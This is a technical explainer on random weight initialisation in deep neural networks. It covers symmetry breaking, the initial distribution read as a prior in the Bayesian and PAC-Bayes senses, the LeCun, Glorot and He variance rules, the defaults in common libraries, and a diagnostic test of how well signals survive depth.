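# Random weight initialisation in deep networks and its use as a prior

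## Why networks start from random weights, and what it means to call their distribution a prior

A deep neural network is a function built from many simple steps, each containing numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the function gives useful answers. These numbers need starting values, and almost everyone draws them at random, usually from a Gaussian or uniform distribution centred on zero. This step is called random weight initialisation, and the distribution is called the network's initial distribution. Engineers care about it because a badly chosen spread makes a deep network train slowly or not at all. Theorists also care about it because whoever sets up the network can fix it before any data come in, which makes it look like what statisticians call a prior. A good deal of work on why trained networks predict well treats it as one.

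### Networks, training and error

The simplest design is the fully connected network. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers, each a row of units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the products, and adds a number called its bias. An activation function then transforms the result before the next layer. The most common one below is ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) defines the first layer as z₁ = W₁x + b₁, the next as z₂ = W₂σ(z₁) + b₂, and so on up to the output. Here x is the input, each W is a matrix of weights, each b is a list of biases, and σ is the activation function. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The number of layers, their widths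 and the way they connect make up the architecture.

A unit's fan-in is the number of inputs feeding it, and its fan-out is the number of units its output feeds. In a network that takes 784-pixel images as input and has one hidden layer of 300 units and ten outputs, each hidden unit has fan-in 784 and fan-out 10. The network has 238,200 weights and 310 biases.

Training the network requires a loss, a number that scores a prediction against the right answer. For classification the natural choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. It doesn't show which way to move a weight, so training normally uses a smoother substitute. Gradient descent computes how fast the average loss on the training examples changes with each weight (the gradient), moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent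 (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples for each step.

Training error is the share of training examples the network gets wrong. People want to know the expected error, the chance of a mistake on a new example from the same source, but nobody can observe it directly. Test error estimates it from examples that played no part in training or choosing the network. A network generalises when its low training error carries over to new examples. Low training error does not guarantee this. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. Its training error is always zero because every training example is its own nearest neighbour, but its expected error is usually higher.

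### Two units that never part

Why draw the starting weights at random, when one could set them all to the same sensible value? A network with one input and two hidden ReLU units is enough to see the trouble. Leave out the biases. Let a₁ and a₂ be the weights into the two units and c₁ and c₂ the weights out of them, so that the output is

f(x) = c₁·ReLU(a₁x) + c₂·ReLU(a₂x).

Suppose the network starts with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and c₁ = c₂ = 0.5, and trains on a single example with input 2 and target 4, using the squared loss (f − y)². Both hidden units output 2, so the network outputs 0.5·2 + 0.5·2 = 2, which is 2 below the target. The gradient for each incoming weight is 2(f − y)·c·x = −4, and for each outgoing weight it is 2(f − y)·ReLU(ax) = −8. With a step size of 0.01, both incoming weights move to 1.04 and both outgoing weights to 0.58. The output rises to about 2.41, but the two units still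 have identical weights, so the next step will change them identically too.

The same argument holds for other numbers. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so if the units are identical, their gradients are identical on every example. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, for the same two-unit case, that drawing batches at random does not help. Each batch still changes both units' weights equally. Setting every weight to zero is worse still in the toy network. Each gradient contains another weight as a factor, so every gradient is zero and no weight changes.

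Identical units limit what the network can represent. With a₁ = 1, a₂ = −1 and both outgoing weights equal to 1, the two units compute the absolute value of x. Identical units can only compute 2c·ReLU(ax), which is zero for all positive x or for all negative x, so training from equal weights can never produce the absolute value. In a larger network the same thing happens across a whole layer, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the result as a network that behaves as if each hidden layer had a single neuron.

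Any set of unequal weights would separate the units, random or not, but independent random draws are the easiest way to get 238,200 of them without an unintended pattern. Once the weights differ, the biases can all start at zero, and they usually do. On real machines, even units that start identical can separate during training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, separates them. Hardware noise, the tiny irregularities in computer arithmetic, does too, but it is unreliable. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) trained a deliberately symmetric network with no other source of difference, and in several runs the units separated too slowly for the network to recover fully within 200 passes through the data.

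### A distribution over weights is a distribution over functions

Every setting of the weights computes some function, so drawing weights at random also draws a function at random. Suppose we draw all four weights of the two-unit network independently from a Gaussian centred on zero. Half the time a₁ and a₂ have the same sign, and the function is zero on one side of the origin. The other half of the time it has a slope on each side and, almost always, a kink at the origin. The function is never a parabola. Choosing a Gaussian for the weights therefore also determines, before we see any data, how likely different functions are.

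A distribution over weights is different from the distribution over functions it produces. Many weight settings give the same function. In the toy network, swapping the two units, or doubling a₁ and halving c₁, leaves the output unchanged for every x. The same distribution over weights also gives quite different functions in different architectures. Without the ReLU, every draw from the toy network is a straight line through the origin. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) put this strongly in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*: "the prior over parameters, in isolation, has no meaning". That is right as far as predictions go, but the spread of the weights still matters because it affects the functions. Doubling the spread of all four weights in the toy network makes its typical output four times as large. In deep networks the effect compounds from layer to layer,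 which is why the He rule ties the variance to the fan-in and the Glorot rule ties it to both fan-in and fan-out.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Much of what follows compares the distribution before the data with a distribution after them, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a distribution Q measured against a reference P, it is the average under Q of ln(Q/P). With two outcomes, to which Q gives probabilities q and 1 − q and P gives p and 1 − p, that comes to

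KL(Q‖P) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The KL divergence of Q from P, written KL(Q‖P), is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (0.53 bits). Swapping P and Q gives 0.51 nats, so KL is not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions. KL(Q‖P) is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when Q gives some probability to an outcome that P rules out.

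Seldin shows that the probability of n tosses of the P coin giving heads and tails in exactly the proportions of Q is at most e^(−n·KL(Q‖P)). For 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, this bound is about 1 in 10^16.

### Belief, reference point, description

People call the initial distribution a prior in three different senses, and arguments that switch between them go wrong. To separate the senses, suppose an architecture can compute only three functions, A, B and C, and that drawing weights from its initial distribution gives A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%.

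In Bayesian inference, the 70% is a degree of belief that A is the right function. Bayes' rule updates the prior by multiplying each function's probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if that function were right, and rescaling so that the total is one. If the data rule out A and fit B and C equally well, B ends up with two thirds and C with one third. The prior and the likelihood fully determine this result, which is called the posterior. Predictions average over all the functions, weighted by the posterior.

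To be a prior in this sense, the initial distribution needs a likelihood to go with it and probabilities that somebody would defend. Wilson and Izmailov split the second requirement in two. The prior should not rule out any function that might be true, however unlikely, and it should put most of its probability on functions that suit the problem. A prior over straight lines fails the first requirement whenever the truth is curved, and more data only concentrate the posterior further on the wrong line. A very flexible network can meet the first requirement and fail the second by spreading its probability too evenly. An initialisation rule designed to keep signals from fading guarantees neither property, so a Bayesian who adopts the initial distribution has to argue for it separately.

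Generalisation bounds use the word "prior" differently. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits the expected error of networks drawn from a posterior by their training error plus a term that grows with the posterior's KL divergence from the prior. Here the posterior can be any distribution, and the prior is just the reference point for measuring the divergence. Putting all the probability on C gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, putting it all on B gives 1.6, and the Bayesian posterior, with two thirds on B and one third on C, gives 1.2. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, call the prior an "analytical device" that the learning algorithm may or may not use. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), the terms arose because David McAllester, who named these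 bounds, noticed that the two distributions resembled a Bayesian's prior and posterior, and they have caused confusion since.

So the second sense does not require the prior to be believable. As Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) say in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, "every valid prior yields a valid bound". A poor prior gives a true but useless bound, such as an error rate below 300%. A prior is valid if it is independent of the data used to measure the training error. For the bound to be finite, the prior must also give some probability wherever the posterior does. Real networks have continuous weights, so a single trained setting has probability zero under a Gaussian prior, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The posterior must therefore be a distribution over settings around the trained one. The prior need not be the initial distribution either. Some of the experiments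 in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) centre the prior on one particular random draw of the initial weights.

In the remaining sense, "prior" simply describes untrained networks. Saying that the architecture has a prior favouring A means that 70% of untrained networks compute A. Anyone can check this without a likelihood or a theorem by sampling networks and counting, provided the samples come from the distribution and architecture actually in use, at the actual scale. Claims of simplicity bias, that random networks tend to compute functions with short descriptions, are of this kind. Untrained networks can also be surprisingly useful. Wilson and Izmailov cite a 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Passing the images through an untrained convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights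 at every position in the image, raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 54% to 71%. But explaining trained networks requires the further premise that training tends to pick functions roughly in proportion to how common they were at the start, and gradient descent was not designed to do that.

### What "data-independent" allows

A distribution over weights is data-independent if it would have been the same for any training sample. It may depend on the number of layers, their widths, the activation function, the input size, and anything the designer knew about the problem beforehand. The He and Glorot rules give data-independent distributions because they depend only on layer sizes. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) notes that the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound may even depend on the process that generates the data, as long as it does not depend on the particular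 sample. By the same reasoning, weights trained on a separately collected data set are data-independent in this sense. An initialisation scheme is data-dependent if it runs a batch of the training images through the network and rescales each layer to suit them.

The most common way to break the rule, though a less obvious one, is to train a network with twenty different starting scales, keep the one that does best on the training sample, and then compute a bound with that scale's distribution as the prior, without accounting for the other nineteen. Each of the twenty bounds might have a 5% chance of being false. If the failures were independent, the chance that at least one is false would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Picking the best scale also makes a false bound more likely to be chosen, because a scale looks better when the training sample happens to understate its network's error. Seldin compares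 this kind of selection to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye.

The proof of a PAC-Bayes bound fails at one step if the prior depends on the training sample. For a network fixed in advance, the training error is an average of independent hits and misses, and the probability that it is below the expected error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. The proof averages a similar quantity over networks drawn from the prior and over possible samples, then swaps the order of the two averages. This swap is invalid if the prior changes with the sample.

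One valid way to tune the scale is to use a prior that mixes several candidates with weights fixed in advance, which Alquier (2021) describes in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. With twenty scales, this prior picks one at random and then draws the weights. The mixture gives every outcome at least a twentieth of the probability that the best scale alone would give it, so the KL term grows by at most ln 20, about 3 nats, which hardly matters with fifty thousand examples. Another way is to split the data. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) requires the prior to be independent of the sample used to evaluate the training error, so a separate portion can be used to choose the prior. Dziugaite and colleagues add that this portion must then be left out of the bound's error estimate and its count of examples, though the network may still train on it.

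None of these repairs removes a looser kind of dependence on the data. Researchers have tested architectures and initialisation rules on the same few public data sets for years, and the ones in common use are partly the ones that did well there. A bound computed on such a data set with a standard network therefore depends on the data more than its formula suggests, and it is hard to say how much more.

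How much it matters if the data influence the prior depends on how the prior is used. A bound becomes invalid unless one of the repairs applies. A Bayesian who picks the scale to fit the data uses the data twice. Many accept this as a practical shortcut, although the resulting prior is no longer a belief held beforehand. A description of the functions that the distribution produces remains valid, since one can count them as easily for a tuned distribution as for any other, but it no longer shows that the architecture favours those functions without help from the data.

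## Choosing the distribution and the variance for an ordinary layer

The spread of the initial weights affects the signal at every layer of a deep network, so a small error in the spread becomes a large one at the output. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of a stack of tanh layers (an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1) whose weights all have standard deviation 0.05. If the layers are 16 units wide, each keeps about 4% of the variance it receives, and 20 of them keep about one part in 10²⁸. A standard deviation of 0.05 would be about right at a width of 400, and in wider layers the sums entering the units would grow from layer to layer. Because no single value suits every layer, the usual rules compute the variance from the layer's size.

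### What one layer does to the size of a signal

Take a unit with n inputs, x₁ to xₙ, and leave out its bias. Before its activation function acts, the unit computes the sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, known as its pre-activation. Suppose we draw the weights independently of each other and of the inputs, from a distribution with mean zero and variance v. Over many draws y averages zero, so its variance is the average of y². Multiplying out the square gives terms such as w₁²x₁² and cross terms such as w₁w₂x₁x₂. The cross terms average zero, because w₁ and w₂ are independent and each averages zero. What remains is

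Var(y) = v·(x₁² + … + xₙ²) = n·v·m,

where n is the fan-in and m is the mean square of the inputs, that is, the average of their squares. This is exact for any fixed input. Published derivations usually assume that the inputs are also independent of one another, but this step works without that assumption. The inputs can be as correlated as neighbouring pixels.

The sum then goes through the activation function, and the rules below differ mainly in what they assume about that step.

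### LeCun's rule: variance 1/fan-in

If the activation function left its input unchanged, the layer would preserve the mean square when n·v = 1, so v = 1/n. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives this rule, now usually called LeCun initialisation. Activation functions at the time were typically S-shaped. Weights that are too large push such a unit onto the flat ends of the S, where the gradient almost vanishes, and weights that are too small leave it in the nearly straight middle.

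The rule assumes inputs with mean zero and variance one, and an activation function that roughly preserves signals of that size. Plain tanh keeps only 39% of the mean square of a standard Gaussian pre-activation, although it shrinks smaller signals less because tanh(y) ≈ y near zero. LeCun preferred 1.7159·tanh(2y/3), which maps 1 to 1 and −1 to −1.

### Glorot's rule: a compromise with the backward pass

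Training also sends gradients backward through the network. The gradient at a unit's output is a sum over the units it feeds, with the same weights as in the forward pass. The calculation above therefore applies with fan-out in place of fan-in, and each layer multiplies the gradient's mean square by fan-out times v.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, wanted both factors to equal one. They assumed independent weights, input features of equal variance, and an activation function that is symmetric about zero and has slope one there. They also assumed signals small enough to stay on the straight part of the curve. The two requirements are then

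fan-in · v = 1 (forward) and fan-out · v = 1 (backward),

which conflict unless the layer has as many outputs as inputs. Their compromise is v = 2/(fan-in + fan-out). Under it the forward and backward factors always add up to 2. For a layer with 784 inputs and 300 outputs, v is 2/1084, the signal's mean square grows by a factor of 1.45, and the gradient's shrinks to 0.55 of what it was.

Their baseline was a uniform distribution between −1/√n and 1/√n, which they called a commonly used heuristic. A uniform distribution between −a and a has variance a²/3, so this one has variance 1/(3n), a third of LeCun's. In layers of equal width, the signal's variance then falls threefold per layer in the forward pass, and the gradient's variance falls threefold per layer in the backward pass. They were surprised at first that the gradients of the weights had about the same size in every layer. A weight's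 gradient is the signal coming into it times the gradient arriving at its unit. The signal shrinks towards the output at the same rate as the arriving gradient shrinks towards the input, so their product is equally small in every layer.

They then trained networks of five hidden layers with 1,000 units each, tuning the learning rate separately for every network. The data were four sets of small images: Shapeset (computer-drawn triangles, parallelograms and ellipses), MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a shrunken ten-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection. Besides tanh they tried softsign, y/(1 + |y|), which flattens more gradually. The test errors, in per cent, were:

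| Activation and initial distribution | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, variance 1/(3n) | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.90 | 70.58 |
| tanh, Glorot | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
| softsign, variance 1/(3n) | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |
| softsign, Glorot | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.80 | 68.13 |

The only large gain was for tanh on Shapeset. Switching from tanh to softsign there, without changing the weights' variance, improved results almost as much.

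These experiments compare a variance close to 1/n with one three times smaller. They do not test the compromise between fan-in and fan-out, because the two are equal between hidden layers of 1,000 units, where Glorot's rule and LeCun's both give 1/1000. Glorot and Bengio report the same gains when layers grow or shrink with depth, but do not compare their rule with the plain 1/fan-in rule. They also warn that the calculation describes only the start of training. Once the weights have adapted to the data, they are no longer independent of the signals. In the baseline networks, gradients at first shrank towards the input, but this pattern soon reversed.

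### He's rule: variance 2/fan-in for ReLU

ReLU breaks Glorot's assumptions because it is neither symmetric nor linear around zero. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) redid the derivation for ReLU.

Suppose the weights have a distribution symmetric about zero and the biases are zero. Then a pre-activation of +3 is exactly as likely as one of −3. ReLU keeps only the positive values, so on average it removes half of the squares:

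E[ReLU(y)²] = ½·E[y²] = ½·n·v·m.

The layer preserves the mean square of its input when ½·n·v = 1, which gives v = 2/n. The argument doesn't assume any Gaussian distribution and holds at any width, but it only describes the average over draws. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) points out that the rule preserves the expected squared length of the signal but not the expected length, and that in a narrow, deep network a typical draw can lose its signal even though the average is preserved.

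He's rule includes a factor of 2 because ReLU halves the mean square, or second moment, of a zero-mean Gaussian input. The next layer's sum depends on this mean square, which the rule keeps constant across layers. Textbooks often say instead that ReLU halves the variance and He's rule doubles it back, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) does, but He and colleagues note that the second moment differs from the variance unless the mean is zero. If y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, ReLU(y) has mean square 0.5 and mean 0.40, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.40² = 0.34. Changing the rule to v = 1/(0.34n) to compensate for that variance would make the mean square grow by 47% per layer, or about 2,100-fold over 20 layers.

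With inputs of mean zero and variance one, the outputs of a wide first hidden layer have mean square 1 but variance 0.68, because their mean is 0.56. Under this rule, the amount a unit's output changes from one input to another can also shrink with depth, even while the mean square stays constant.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope a instead of setting them to zero. The negative half then contributes a² times its squares, and the condition becomes

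½·(1 + a²)·n·v = 1, or v = 2/((1 + a²)·n).

With a = 0.01, v is almost exactly the value given by He's rule. With a = 0.25, the initial value He and colleagues used for learnable slopes, v is 1.88/n. With a = 1, the function is a straight line and v is 1/n, as in LeCun's rule.

For another activation function f, the same recipe gives v = 1/(c·n), where c is the average of f(z)² for a standard Gaussian z. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, has c ≈ 0.425, so v ≈ 2.35/n. (*Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a somewhat higher c, between 0.45 and 0.5.) The balance holds at every scale for ReLU, because doubling the input doubles the output, but for GELU and tanh it holds only while the pre-activations have variance one. Libraries usually express the variance through a gain, a number that multiplies the standard deviation 1/√n. The documentation for the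 deep-learning library PyTorch, *torch.nn.init* (2019), recommends a gain of √2 for ReLU and 5/3 for tanh, whereas the recipe gives 1.59 for tanh.

### Fan-in or fan-out

The backward version of He's argument also produces a factor of one half, because ReLU's slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability and so blocks half of the gradients. The condition for stable gradients is therefore v = 2/fan-out. Unlike the forward derivation, this one assumes that whether a unit is switched on is independent of the gradient arriving at it from above.

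He and colleagues show that either version works. If every layer uses fan-out, the forward factor for one layer is fan-in divided by fan-out. When these ratios are multiplied across the network, everything cancels except the first fan-in and the last fan-out. In a convolutional network whose layers grow from 64 filters to 512, the forward mean square falls to 64/512, or an eighth, of its initial value. This loss does not compound with depth, and all of their networks converged with either version. Their main runs used fan-out, whereas PyTorch's functions for He's rule use fan-in by default.

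*Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* recommends fan-in, arguing that the forward signal matters more in practice. It cites its own experiments, where fan-in He weights converged faster and more stably than Glorot weights. But the He variance is also twice the Glorot variance whenever fan-in and fan-out are equal, so the experiments support that factor of two for ReLU but give little evidence about which fan to use.

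### What He's experiments compared

When He's rule appeared, many people drew all the weights of an image classifier from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01. Networks with more than about eight convolutional layers then had trouble converging. The VGG team, which built a leading image classifier of the time, avoided this by training a shallower network first and starting the deeper one from its weights. He and colleagues applied their formula to a VGG network with ten convolutional layers and got standard deviations from 0.021 to 0.059, so 0.01 was too small for every layer. They calculated that using 0.01 instead would make the gradient reaching the second convolutional layer about 17,000 times smaller.

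They compared it directly with Glorot's rule in its forward form, v = 1/n, which shrinks the signal by a factor of √2 per layer with ReLU. This formula is the same as LeCun's rule, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* also gives it under the name Xavier, so the name alone does not identify which formula someone used.

Over 22 layers, the shrinkage is a factor of about 2,000. A 22-layer network still learned with either initialisation, though it began to improve earlier with He's weights. Over 30 layers, the factor is about 33,000. A network of 27 convolutional and three fully connected layers converged with He's weights, but with variance 1/n its gradients vanished and training stalled completely. The variance argument doesn't establish where between these depths training starts to stall. The two networks also differed in size, since the 22-layer one was a large model and the 30-layer one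 was a small model with extra layers.

He's rule made no clear difference to accuracy in networks that could be trained with either rule. In a 14-layer network, the top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, was 33.82% with He's weights and 33.90% with the 1/n weights. A 30-layer network that trained only with He's weights had an error of 38.56%, clearly worse than the 14-layer network. The experiments are therefore evidence that the choice of weights affects which networks gradient descent can train, but not that He's weights lead to better functions.

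Even these networks did not follow the rule in every layer. Pixel values ran from about −128 to 128, and because the rule preserves the size of the signal, the outputs could be similarly large and overflow the softmax, the final step that turns outputs into probabilities. He and colleagues therefore gave the first two fully connected layers a standard deviation of 0.01 and the last one 0.001, whereas the rule gives 0.022 for a fan-in of 4,096. They could also have rescaled the input. For the network's first layer, the derivation strictly gives a variance of 1/n, since no ReLU has acted on the input, but they used 2/n there too because a single extra factor of two does no harm.

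*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives a simpler demonstration that changes only the variance. It passes random inputs through 20 ReLU layers of 100 units and measures the standard deviation of the output, which is 0.000391 with v = 1/n, 0.776 with v = 2/n and 519 with v = 4/n. In theory, each doubling of v should multiply the output by √2 per layer, or by 1,024 over 20 layers. The measured ratios are about 2,000 and 670, but differences of that size are unsurprising in single random draws of a network only 100 units wide.

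### Convolutional layers

A filter in a convolutional layer is a small set of weights that moves across the image. If it covers k by k positions and reads c channels (the grids of numbers, such as red, green and blue, that make up its input), each output is a sum of k²·c products. The fan-in is therefore k²·c, and the rules above apply unchanged. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) uses the same count. A 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels has fan-in 9 × 64 = 576, so He's standard deviation is √(2/576), or 0.059. Reusing the weights at every position makes neighbouring outputs correlated but does not change each output's variance.

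A k-by-k convolution with d filters has a fan-out of k²·d. The table gives standard deviations for two layers, with the matching uniform limits in brackets. One is a fully connected layer from 512 units to 512. The other is a 3-by-3 convolution from 64 channels to 128, which has a fan-in of 576 and a fan-out of 1,152.

| Rule | Variance | Fully connected, 512 to 512 | 3-by-3 convolution, 64 to 128 |
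|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/fan-in | 0.0442 (±0.077) | 0.0417 (±0.072) |
| Glorot | 2/(fan-in + fan-out) | 0.0442 (±0.077) | 0.0340 (±0.059) |
| He, fan-in | 2/fan-in | 0.0625 (±0.108) | 0.0589 (±0.102) |
| He, fan-out | 2/fan-out | 0.0625 (±0.108) | 0.0417 (±0.072) |
| PyTorch default | 1/(3·fan-in) | 0.0255 (±0.044) | 0.0241 (±0.042) |

The counts k²·c and k²·d are not always exact. Many networks pad the image with zeros so that the filter can reach its edges. In a corner, a 3-by-3 filter then reads only four real positions out of nine, so the variance there is four ninths of its value in the interior. If the filter moves two positions at a time, each input feeds only about a quarter of the outputs that the fan-out formula counts. If the layer splits its channels into groups that do not mix, the fan-in is divided by the number of groups, and PyTorch's default initialisation accounts for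 this.

### Gaussian, uniform, truncated or orthogonal

The derivations fix the variance of the weights but not the shape of their distribution. Glorot and Bengio stated their rule for a uniform distribution and He and colleagues used a Gaussian, though the latter note that swapping distributions is straightforward. A uniform distribution with standard deviation s has limits ±√3·s. For a layer with fan-in 512, He's rule gives a standard deviation of 0.0625, so the uniform limits are about ±0.108.

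In a wide layer, choosing between the Gaussian and uniform shapes has very little effect on the functions a network starts with. Each pre-activation is a sum of hundreds of independent terms, and such sums are close to Gaussian whatever the shape of the terms' distribution. Kurtosis, the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance, is a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 1.8 for a uniform distribution. With 512 inputs of equal size, a pre-activation computed from uniform weights has kurtosis 2.998. With only three, such as the coordinates of a point in space, it has kurtosis 2.6, and the choice of shape might have a noticeable effect.

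A truncated Gaussian is sampled by drawing from a Gaussian and redrawing any value beyond some cutoff, usually two standard deviations. This prevents the occasional very large weight, but it also reduces the spread. Cutting at two standard deviations leaves 0.880 of the original standard deviation and 77% of the variance. Without a correction, a 20-layer ReLU network on He's rule would end up with about 0.6% of its intended mean square. Dividing the desired standard deviation by 0.880 before drawing corrects this. For a final standard deviation of 0.0625, one draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.0711 and cuts at ±0.142.

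The cutoffs of PyTorch's truncated Gaussian are absolute values, −2 and 2 by default, not multiples of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.0625, the cutoffs lie 32 standard deviations from the mean, so the function in effect returns an ordinary Gaussian. Anyone who applies the correction factor but keeps the default cutoffs gets a standard deviation 14% too large.

Orthogonal initialisation draws a random matrix whose rows (or columns, whichever are fewer) have length one and are at right angles to each other, so the weights are not independent. A square matrix of this kind rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. A square Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1/n preserves the squared length only on average. It stretches some directions almost twofold and shrinks others nearly to zero, and stacking such matrices compounds the distortion.

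The entries of an n-by-n orthogonal matrix have mean square 1/n, so multiplying the matrix by √2 gives the same variance as He's rule, and the variance argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other. ReLU removes part of the advantage of orthogonal weights, since it zeroes about half of the rotated vector's entries and the length lost depends on the draw. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* finds that scaled orthogonal weights, like He's, preserve the expected squared length but neither the mean nor the variance of the length.

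The orthogonal rule and He's rule also give different variances in layers that are not square. The entries of the orthogonal matrix have mean square 1/784 whether the layer goes from 784 units to 300 or from 300 to 784. This is 1/fan-in in the first case and 1/fan-out in the second. In the widening layer, the matrix preserves the input's total length but spreads it over more units, so the mean square per unit falls to 300/784 of its input value unless the gain makes up for it.

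*Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and selects particular matrices from this family (the Stiefel manifold is the set of matrices with orthonormal columns). In the regime it analyses, the units' inputs are so strongly positive that ReLU acts almost like the identity, which keeps units from dying (outputting zero for every input). Such a network presumably also starts out close to a linear function, which may be good for training but is a stronger assumption about functions than He's rule implies.

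The shape of the distribution matters more in a PAC-Bayes bound than in training, because the prior must give probability to every region where the posterior does. A Gaussian does this for all settings of the weights, and its KL divergence from another Gaussian has a simple formula. A uniform or truncated prior gives no probability beyond its limits, so a Gaussian posterior has infinite divergence from it, however little of the posterior lies outside those limits. Orthogonal matrices form a thin surface in the space of all matrices, so any posterior that spreads off this surface also has infinite divergence from an orthogonal prior. A plain Gaussian is therefore a good choice for anyone who plans to compute such a bound, even though it makes hardly any difference to training.

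### What the libraries do by default

Most networks start with weights drawn from their library's default distribution. In PyTorch's *Linear*, the ordinary fully connected layer, both weights and biases come from a uniform distribution between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the fan-in. The variance is therefore 1/(3n), the same as in the baseline that Glorot and Bengio set out to improve on in 2010.

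This is hard to see in the source code. PyTorch's *linear.py* calls the function for He's uniform distribution, but with a leaky slope of √5. The gain is then √(2/(1 + 5)) = √(1/3), and the limit is √(1/3)·√(3/n) = 1/√n. The slope was chosen to reproduce an older default and doesn't describe any activation in the network. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *nn.Linear default weight initialisation assumes leaky relu activation*, the original code was meant to follow LeCun's 1998 paper. That code, quoted in another thread, *CNN default initialization understanding*, computes 1/√n under the name "stdv" and then uses it as the limit of a uniform distribution. LeCun's 1/√n is a standard deviation, so the code gives a third of his variance.

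In a ReLU network without biases, each layer multiplies the mean square activation by ½·n·1/(3n) = 1/6, so ten layers reduce it by a factor of about 60 million. The default biases stop the activations from vanishing but do not preserve the signal from the input. With biases of variance 1/(3n), a mean square of m becomes m/6 + 1/(6n) in the next layer and settles at 1/(5n), or about 0.0004 for layers of 512 units. By then nearly all of the mean square comes from the biases, and the output is almost the same for every input. In a network of two or three layers, the loss of signal is mild and training can compensate for it, and layers that renormalise their signals hide it.

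Keras has long used Glorot's uniform distribution with zero biases for its dense and convolutional layers. JAX has no layers of its own, but Flax, a common library for building networks on it, has long used a truncated Gaussian with LeCun's variance and zero biases. With ReLU and equal widths, both defaults halve the mean square at each layer, so it shrinks about a thousandfold over ten layers. None of these three defaults is He's rule, so a plain deep ReLU network needs it set explicitly, with the biases at zero. Residual networks and transformers need further changes to the variance.

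Even the explicit call can go wrong, because PyTorch reads the fan-in from the shape of the weight matrix and assumes that outputs come first. If a custom layer stores a 784-to-300 matrix with inputs first, PyTorch takes 300 as the fan-in and makes the variance 2.6 times too large. A quick check is to measure the standard deviation of a newly initialised layer. A layer with fan-in and fan-out of 512 has 262,144 weights, enough to estimate the standard deviation to within a fraction of a per cent. In this layer, a value near 0.0625 indicates He's rule, 0.044 indicates LeCun's or Glorot's, and 0.0255 indicates PyTorch's default.

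## Checking that signals and gradients survive depth

The variance rules apply to one layer at a time, and each relies on an assumption about the activation function, the inputs or the width that may not hold in a real network. Passing data through a newly initialised network and measuring the signal at each layer can reveal the resulting errors before training.

### The test

One can check a network by running about a hundred inputs, prepared exactly as for training, through freshly drawn weights and recording three quantities at every layer. The first is the mean square of the pre-activations. The second is the correlation between pairs of inputs, which is the inner product of their pre-activation vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It helps to include both pairs of unrelated inputs and pairs made of an input and a slightly perturbed copy. The third is the mean square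 of the loss gradient with respect to the pre-activations. The gradient with respect to the weights is a poor substitute because, as Glorot and Bengio saw, the signal can shrink going forward while the gradient shrinks going backward, leaving their product the same size in every layer. The measurement should be repeated for about twenty fresh draws, with the results of each draw kept separate.

| Pattern across layers | Likely fault | What to change |
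|---|---|---|
| The mean square falls or grows by a constant factor | Weight variance too small or too large | Divide the weight variance by that factor (exact for ReLU without biases) |
| The mean square is steady, unrelated inputs soon reach correlation 1, and the gradient shrinks towards the input | Weights too small compared with the biases | Raise the weight variance or lower the bias variance |
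| The mean square is steady, perturbed copies drift away from their originals, and the gradient grows towards the input | Weights too large | Lower the weight variance |
| The average over draws is steady, but most draws shrink and a few grow | Network too narrow for its depth | Widen or shorten the network, or use orthogonal weights |

Recording only the average mean square would reveal only the first fault. The list is complete, however, for the forward pass of a fully connected network with Gaussian weights. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2019), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, prove that the joint distribution of the outputs of such a network, at any width, depends on the inputs only through their lengths and inner products.

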